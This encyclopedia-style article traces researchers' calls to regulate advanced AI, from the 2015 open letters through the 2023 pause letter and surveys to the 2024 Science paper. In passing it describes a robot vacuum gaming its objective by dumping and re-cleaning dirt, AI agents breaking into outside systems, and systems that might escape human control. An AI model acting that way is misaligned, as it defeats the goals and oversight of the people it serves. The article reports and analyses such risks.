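# Calls by AI Researchers for Regulation of Advanced AI

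## Technical and regulatory guardrails, and the two open letters of 2015

Calls for the regulation of advanced AI are open letters, statements and papers in which people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) ask governments to set binding rules for it. They have appeared since 2015, and far more often since 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. The signatories generally accept that engineers can make AI systems safer, but they doubt that engineering alone will be enough.

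### Basic terms

A technical guardrail is a safety measure that engineers build into an AI system or its surroundings, for instance by training, testing, monitoring or isolating the system. A regulatory guardrail is a rule that a public authority sets and can enforce, such as a licensing requirement, a reporting duty, liability for damage or a ban.

Suppose a language model can program well enough to help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. Its developer can train it to refuse such requests, which is a technical guardrail. A legislature can require the developer to prove before release that the model does refuse, which is a regulatory one. The law still relies on the training to make the model refuse, and on a test that outsiders can trust. If there is no such law, each developer decides whether its model's refusals are reliable enough, and a competitor in a hurry may settle for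 less. The law gives that decision to a public authority, which must be able to tell a sound proof from a poor one.

A developer may also make a voluntary commitment, a public promise to run the test. Customers and journalists can hold a broken promise against the company, but no authority can enforce it.

Most of the recent proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many tie a duty to a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a stricter rule or safeguard applies. In the hospital example, the duty to prove refusal might begin only when a model can break into a standard test network, so the maker of a spelling checker would be exempt. AI agents pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. They complicate the example because a model that refuses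 to explain an attack may still carry out a step of that attack during another task.

### January 2015: a request for research

The Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, published two open letters in 2015, about six months apart. The first followed a conference the institute held in Puerto Rico at the start of January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a research centre in Cambridge, reports just over 70 signatories on 11 January. A week later there were more than 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015).

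The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research into making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", which it explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It named no government, company or funding body as the addressee, but in practice the signatories were addressing their own field and its funders. They included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The request was mild enough that people who would later disagree sharply about regulation could all sign it.

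The letter focused on research because of how the field had grown. AI had become commercially valuable, so even a small gain in performance was worth a great deal of money and drew further investment. Work on what the systems were for, and on whether they would behave as intended, had no similar financial incentive. The field had concentrated, in the letter's words, on techniques "largely neutral with respect to purpose".

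A document attached to the letter filled in the programme. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the first draft with Daniel Dewey of Oxford and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the institute. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, sorted the engineering work under four headings:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
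- validity, or making sure that a system which meets them does nothing unwanted;
- security against manipulation by outsiders;
- control, meaning that people can still correct the system once it is running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treats verification and validity as separate problems because a system can be proved to meet its formal requirements and still do harm. A theorem about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ contains the wrong requirements. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again, which satisfies ψ. Nobody can verify ψ itself, because "beneficial"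 has no separate formal definition to check it against.

Russell and his co-authors used an insurance analogy to justify funding research on AI that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagreed widely about the chance of building such AI, but few would say with great confidence that it was negligible, and it makes sense to pay a modest premium to insure against a fire that will probably never happen. This argument adequately supports a research budget, but a prohibition would need much stronger support because it would require giving up more.

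"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also raised legal and policy questions, including whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, whether states could enforce such a ban, and how to judge an AI policy. Possible criteria included whether others can verify compliance, whether the policy can adapt to changing circumstances, and whether it avoids stifling useful technology. The paper also noted that governments would need to draw on expertise, perhaps through a panel of professionals and academics, and cited legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. This was an early, tentative version of an argument that later became central to the calls for regulation.

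Part of the request was met almost at once. On 15 January Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a gift of $10 million for research grants. The institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reported the gift as the start of a global research programme. The institute planned to give most of the grants to AI researchers and the rest to work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. Asking for research has a large practical advantage, because one donor can start a research programme in a few days without anybody else's consent.

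The letter still met with some suspicion inside the field. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) protested against the label "anti-AI" in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the version of the priorities document published in a journal a year later. They also placed the duty to ensure a good outcome on AI researchers themselves.

### July 2015: a request for a ban

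The second letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, presented it on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Unlike the first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a prohibition, ending with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

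The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. This would include an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit a set description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because people make the targeting decisions for both.

The letter has no named addressee, but CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) called it an open letter to the United Nations. Communications of the ACM (2015), the magazine of the main American computing society, quoted Walsh as saying that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along".

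The signatories wanted a ban to prevent an arms race. They predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that if one major military power pressed ahead, the others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or costly raw material, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and eventually terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories knew the familiar arguments that such weapons spare the lives of the owner's soldiers and that they make it easier to go to war, but considered both secondary to whether the race should start at all.

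The letter also cited a professional motive, saying that AI researchers did not want others to tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash against it. Most chemists and biologists do not want to build chemical or biological weapons, and backed the treaties against them. Physicists likewise supported the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers.

More research would not have addressed the signatories' fear. Work on verification, validity, security and control protects people from systems that fail to do what their owners want, whereas the signatories feared weapons that worked as intended. Restraint by one laboratory or army would not have helped much either, since its rivals could carry on. Only a rule that also bound the rivals would have addressed the fear, and for armies that meant an agreement between states.

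But the same facts that made the weapons frightening also made a ban hard to police. A nuclear weapons treaty can work partly by controlling rare materials, but autonomous weapons require none, according to the July letter. Russell and Tegmark had asked in January whether states could enforce such a ban and how they should define "meaningful human control". The July letter gives examples of what does and does not count as an autonomous weapon, but it does not explain how to enforce a ban, and its request uses "meaningful human control" without defining it.

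The letter had broad support, including from a substantial part of the profession's leadership, but most signatures came from outside the field. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from other people within a day or so. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 20,171 signatures, of which 2,981, or about one in seven, came from AI and robotics researchers. The total has since passed 34,000. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) noted when it welcomed the letter that the researchers included more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations.

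### The talks in Geneva

This call has had longer to take effect than any other call by AI researchers for a binding rule. The forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It was a reasonable choice, since its members had banned blinding lasers there in 1995. They agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of that series, they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They extended the group's work in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group adopted its own report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a meeting transcript from the United Nations (2026).

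A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which found that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. They argued that the existing laws of war were not made for automated targeting. Russia replied that those laws already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

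The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the last days. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it is specific. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, meaning that states had not agreed on them. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody present seemed able to explain. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate"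 and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Thirteen years of discussion have produced a mandate for the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding law (ICRC, 2026). Tegmark, who helped organize the 2015 letter, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states were content to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

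Autonomous weapons have developed faster than diplomatic efforts to regulate them. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper written for the conference, described them as already a reality and spreading fast. Activists quoted by ABC News were more cautious, saying that drones able to strike on their own had been used in a few conflict zones but not widely. Both accounts support the signatories' forecast that such weapons were "years, not decades" away, though their proposed remedy has had less success.

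The dates alone do not justify crediting the letter with the outcome, limited as it is. Two years before the letter appeared, states had already agreed to hold the talks, and the second meeting of experts took place in April 2015, three months before the letter's release in Buenos Aires. Walsh's own phrase about moving the talks along implies that they were already under way. The formal expert group was set up after the letter, in 2016, but it also followed three rounds of meetings whose reports went to the same governments. Many others were pushing too, including Stop Killer Robots, which was campaigning before the letter. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly appealed for a ban in 2023 and again in August 2026, as The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Showing that the letter made a difference would require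 something like a government that changed its position and gave the researchers' warning as the reason. The letter may well have lent the campaign some technical authority, but that is hard to measure.

Most governments taking part came to favour binding rules, so the lack of a ban does not show that the letter failed to persuade. The obstacle was a procedure that lets any one state block an agreement. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Willing states could write their own treaty, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and the 2015 letter was above all an attempt to stop an arms race between major military powers.

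## The 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk

The July 2015 letter was about a military race, but by early 2023 many AI researchers were worrying about one between companies. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had drawn enormous public interest, and when Microsoft built it into the search engine Bing, chief executive Satya Nadella announced that "a race starts today". Google shifted its focus to AI projects and set up a fast-track review for new releases. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) recount both episodes in *Why They're Worried*, an interview study of people who signed the pause letter that followed.

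The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Its premise is that AI companies were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

### The clauses of the pause letter

The institute first argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the better founded that confidence must be. Civil engineers already work this way. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Struckman that an engineer with a new idea for a bridge does not simply build it and let the public try it.

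OpenAI had already accepted part of the pause letter's argument, writing that independent review before training might become important "at some point" and that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute quoted this passage and replied, "That point is now," so their stated positions on these measures differed only on timing.

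In the clause that made the headlines, the letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to include all the key developers, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. Three days after publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market.

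The letter's weak point was that it set a capability threshold without saying how to measure it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute's explanation did not resolve this, because it referred to models "larger than GPT-4", and a smaller model with better training data can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders could not have applied the size test either.

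"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies could not quickly agree to pause. This was the only clause that would have used state power to stop anyone from training a model. But a government can enforce a moratorium only if it knows who is training what, and in March 2023 the United States had no rule requiring companies to report large training runs.

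The letter also called for laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a very demanding standard. In a footnote, the institute claimed ample legal precedent for this standard. As an example it cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A system can meet that test while there is still considerable room for reasonable doubt about its safety. Six months also looks short for this work, given the verification difficulties that Russell and his co-authors described in 2015.

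The last demand received less attention than the pause, though it would have changed more. While the pause ran, developers were to work with policymakers on a set of lasting institutions:

- capable new regulators dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking and similar systems that help people tell synthetic media from real and trace leaked models;
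- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will bring.

Only the letter's call for funding resembles the request of January 2015. A regulator, a tracking system and a liability rule all need legislation, which usually takes longer than six months. The pause also depended on an authority that the letter proposed to set up during the pause. Training a frontier model occupies a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, so an authority that tracked those chips could check whether a company had really stopped.

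The institute listed four precedents as proof that society can stop a technology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes viruses more dangerous to study them) and eugenics. These precedents are imperfect because none of them had hundreds of millions of customers or several of the world's richest companies competing to sell it.

Bengio and Musk signed, as they had in 2015, and so did Russell. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed the letter in March. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute's page now shows 31,810.

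### No pause followed

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March. None of them stopped training larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, said the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to pace frontier AI deliberately.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the letter, explained to Kupiec why a voluntary pause was unlikely. The companies believed that the winner might take the whole market, and none of them trusted the others to stop. The moratorium clause was meant to solve this problem by binding every company at once.

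Governments can also be in a race, which gives them the same reason as companies not to pause. After AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems in 2026, industry leaders including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more moderate pace. President Trump refused, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

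The letter may still have slowed some companies down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed it, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and that they had probably slowed a little. He conceded that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without the letter.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Unlike the letter, the statement proposes no remedy and does not name anyone who should find one.

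The extinction statement was deliberately brief. Its preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that a succinct text might "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving the subject into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming eccentric.

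The one-sentence statement drew signatures from people who had not signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no executives from Meta did. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories on the day of release.

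Company heads could sign the one-sentence statement because it required nothing of them. By signing the pause letter, Altman would have promised to stop work on GPT-4's successor while rivals who had not signed carried on. A "global priority" is compatible with almost any policy, so a supporter of a moratorium could read the statement as an argument for one, and the head of a laboratory as an argument for a larger safety team. The research letter of January 2015 had gained broad support in much the same way.

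The company heads who signed the statement could have meant it and still kept training AI systems. Someone who fears extinction, and also fears that a less careful rival will build the dangerous system first, has reason to do both. Such a person lacks a safe way to stop, and the statement did not offer one.

By signing the statement, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic acknowledged the risk of extinction, and officials could no longer dismiss it as a worry of outsiders. The statement was much less useful for holding signatories to account, because nobody can show that one of them has broken it. Later calls again proposed remedies. For example, a 2024 paper in *Science* recommended what governments should do, and a 2025 statement asked for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

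### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The pause letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded with their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but rejected nearly everything else in it as "fearmongering and AI hype".

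Their first objection was that the letter directed concern towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They traced this to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future and that they called a dangerous ideology.

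They also objected that if people talk about an AI system as a mind with purposes of its own, they may stop asking who built it and who profits from it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They saw the race as a series of business decisions that regulation could change, not as a fate to which society must adapt.

Gebru and colleagues also called for regulation, and in places were more specific than the letter. They wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to hold builders accountable for what their products put out. They also wanted migrants, gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing outputs to have a say. They argued that AI academics were no better qualified to decide than technology executives, since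 many of those academics depended on Silicon Valley for money.

The pause letter raised propaganda and job losses and called for watermarking and liability, so some critics overstated their case when they claimed it addressed none of the ongoing harms. However, it did not mention the workers and artists whose labor goes into AI systems.

One answer to the dispute is that both kinds of harm call for similar institutions. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an October 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice, took this position and requested three American policies to address present harms and emerging threats together. The argument has considerable merit. An authority that can demand a model's training records can check them for both stolen books and instructions for making a pathogen. A liability rule gives a company a reason to prevent both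 defamatory and disastrous answers.

However, the overlap is only partial. Rules that apply above a threshold of computing power would miss a small, crude program that wrongly refuses people welfare payments, and a duty to disclose training data would not stop a company from training a system it could not control. The two camps also disagree about whether a regulator with a limited budget should hire labour inspectors or security engineers first.

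### What the signers meant by signing

Journalists often treated the signatories as a group who all believed in the pause and feared extinction. To find out what signatories thought, Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, sent 143 messages to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories on five continents, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

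Almost none of these signatories had signed with any real hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

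Signatories of the pause letter wanted to get attention from developers, regulators and the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including some from industry, agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

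None of the interviewees thought the market alone could manage AI, but they differed widely on how strict the rules should be. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted regulators to be able to examine the data and training of new models, but did not want OpenAI to stop anything. Barto favoured strong regulation of industry but not of research. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, suggested restricting public access to the largest models and perhaps capping model size in some domains. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely develop anything beyond GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of human extinction was reason enough not to try.

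Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, without peer review, and acknowledged its "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and those may have been the ones with the most to explain. Even so, 21 conversations are enough to show that a signature is poor evidence of belief in any particular clause. It seems to be better evidence of a general wish for regulation, since even interviewees who disliked the letter shared that wish. The interviews cannot show what researchers who declined to sign were thinking.

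### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach those researchers, although most people ignore surveys too. The best-known was in October 2023, a few months after the two statements. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that ran the survey, wrote to about 20,000 researchers and paid those who took part, and 15% responded, according to its *FAQ*.

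Respondents estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even so, 68% thought machines that surpass people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, the issue raised by the pause letter of March 2023. They also reported broad agreement that research on reducing risk deserved higher priority, which had been the request of January 2015.

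Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea they ask about. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to complete the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich's complaint. Someone who has hardly considered a question and has to give a percentage may well write 5% for lack of a better answer.

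A team at University College London asked an open question instead. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts, in criticising their method, uses a rate of about 4%, which counts only the responses they analysed.

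O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of the answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and it suggests that ordinary researchers' worries are closer to those in "Stochastic Parrots" than to the Center for AI Safety's statement. But the figure is low partly because they counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up to about a tenth of the answers. The result is also consistent with the AI Impacts survey, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

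O'Donovan and colleagues found more agreement among researchers about rules than public disputes would suggest. Two thirds of respondents thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, and 43% of those in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators first, almost as many as in universities (47%). Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were much more likely to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", so expecting very powerful AI evidently does not make every researcher want a pause. The same group was also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, at 5% against 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

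Few surveys cover regulation directly. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts, like the American public, wanted more regulation. They also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, 77% of whom prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers only AI that might have experiences of its own, but its results bear on the choice between technical safeguards and regulation. About 250 AI researchers rated a series of proposals, with 0 as neutral. "Governments should pass regulation now" averaged −0.09 among researchers and 0.81 among the public. Researchers gave much stronger support to the proposal that developers should put safeguards in place now (0.79), and they firmly rejected the proposal that governments should never regulate (−1.17).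 Their answers might differ for AI that can hack or design pathogens, where the danger is easier to picture.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey in which the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading that research may make people worry, but it is just as possible that people who are already worried choose to read it.

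The newest studies come closer to the pause letter's theme. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others at universities. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The fear is of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth, and the group did not agree on what governments should do about it. Several explained why particular remedies might be worse than the problem. The interviews provide useful detail on people's reasons, but we cannot infer from 25 selected researchers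 how common a view is.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That would be a marked change from the split of 2023, though part of the difference could come from asking different people a different question. Wording does affect the public's answers. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, each with its own question, and the share of American adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

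## The 2024 Science paper asking for expert regulators who can act fast

The pause letter described its proposed institutions in a few lines, and the extinction statement described none. In October 2023, 24 researchers set out in more detail what governments should do. Russell, one of the 24, told TIME that officials had accepted that the risks were real and were now asking AI researchers, "What is to be done?" *Science* published the final version of their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), on 20 May 2024.

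By then the paper had 25 authors, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died shortly before it appeared. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who had signed none of the earlier letters, joined because the paper's tone was more cautiously optimistic. TIME pointed out that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. The paper is still the fullest statement of the case for regulation because it gives reasons for each measure that readers can check.

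### Why regulators would need expertise and speed

Bengio and colleagues want national regulators to have "strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly". Their argument for this has four premises.

One reason the paper gives for needing regulators who can act fast is that AI progress may be sudden. Each year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. If these trends are independent, the effective computing power behind the largest models was growing about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). Technology companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and AI was already helping people write code and design chips, which could speed up progress further. The paper gives no date for AI that outperforms people in many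 critical fields, but asks governments to take seriously the possibility that it could arrive "within the current decade or the next".

Later measurements of hacking ability support this premise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 over a year and the second by 5.9, and newer models have since exceeded the second projection too. This growth is fast but not sudden. Still, if a specialist institute's estimate can be this far off after three months, a legislature planning several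 years ahead will probably do worse.

Bengio and colleagues also doubted that technical work would succeed in time. Nobody yet knew how to make a capable system reliably honest with the people overseeing it, make it behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, or interpret its inner workings. More computing power makes models more capable but does not solve these problems, and some may need a breakthrough. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may display it in a slightly different setting or after further training.

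The pause letter had already relied on the third premise, that a company loses ground to competitors if it alone is careful. Bengio and colleagues extend this premise to the users of AI. As AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to cut back on people who check the systems' decisions, or lose to rivals that make those cuts.

Finally, detailed statutes go out of date quickly. The paper mostly takes this for granted, but OpenAI's testing of its forthcoming model Astra in summer 2026 illustrates it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent software flaws (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A law that required ExploitBench by name would have needed amending that summer, whereas an agency with its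 own experts could have switched tests.

Each premise rules out an easier solution. If progress were slow, legislatures could deal with problems as they arose. If safety research were certain to succeed, or if companies could wait for it, voluntary measures might be enough. And if statutes stayed up to date, ordinary inspectors could enforce them. This is a good argument that governments need an expert agency with some discretion, but, as Bengio and colleagues admit, it does not show that they can build one.

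### The instruments

Automatic triggers address the problem of timing by having a legislature agree in advance on capability milestones and the duties that follow from each. If AI advances rapidly, strict duties apply without a new vote, and if progress slows, the requirements relax. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can therefore support the same law, since a sceptic will expect the strict duties never to apply. The triggers work only if somebody notices when a model reaches a milestone, and if the milestone comes well before the danger.

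To notice it, governments need to know what companies are building. The paper asks regulators to require:

- registration of key information about frontier systems and their training data, from development onwards;
- incident reports;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- monitoring of model development and of supercomputer use;
- access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development.

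The auditors would work on site, examine the model's internals and be able to train it further. The extra training matters because a model trained to refuse a request may still be able to carry it out. An auditor who trains the refusals away can see what the model would do for someone who stole it.

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write them. Requiring one shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so a regulator can step in without first showing that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose safety cases partly because it was "unclear if governments can quickly build the immense expertise" needed to evaluate models reliably themselves, while developers know their own systems well. Governments would still set the acceptable level of risk, employ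 experts and outside auditors to assess the cases, run their own tests, and hold developers liable for false claims.

Developers would be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The paper includes harm that foreseeably results from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict, so a company could not defend itself by saying it had not expected what the model did. But companies would pay only after the damage was done, and none could pay for a very large catastrophe.

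Bengio and colleagues called for stronger powers over exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control. They said governments should be ready to license the development of these systems, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, halt their development or release, and require security that can withstand a foreign state's hackers. They wanted governments to build the capacity to issue and refuse licences before any model needed one, and did not say that any model in 2024 did.

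Laws take time, so in the meantime companies should publish if-then commitments, which are promises to take specified safety measures if specified capabilities appear. Outsiders should scrutinize these promises, and regulators should base standards for everyone on the best of them.

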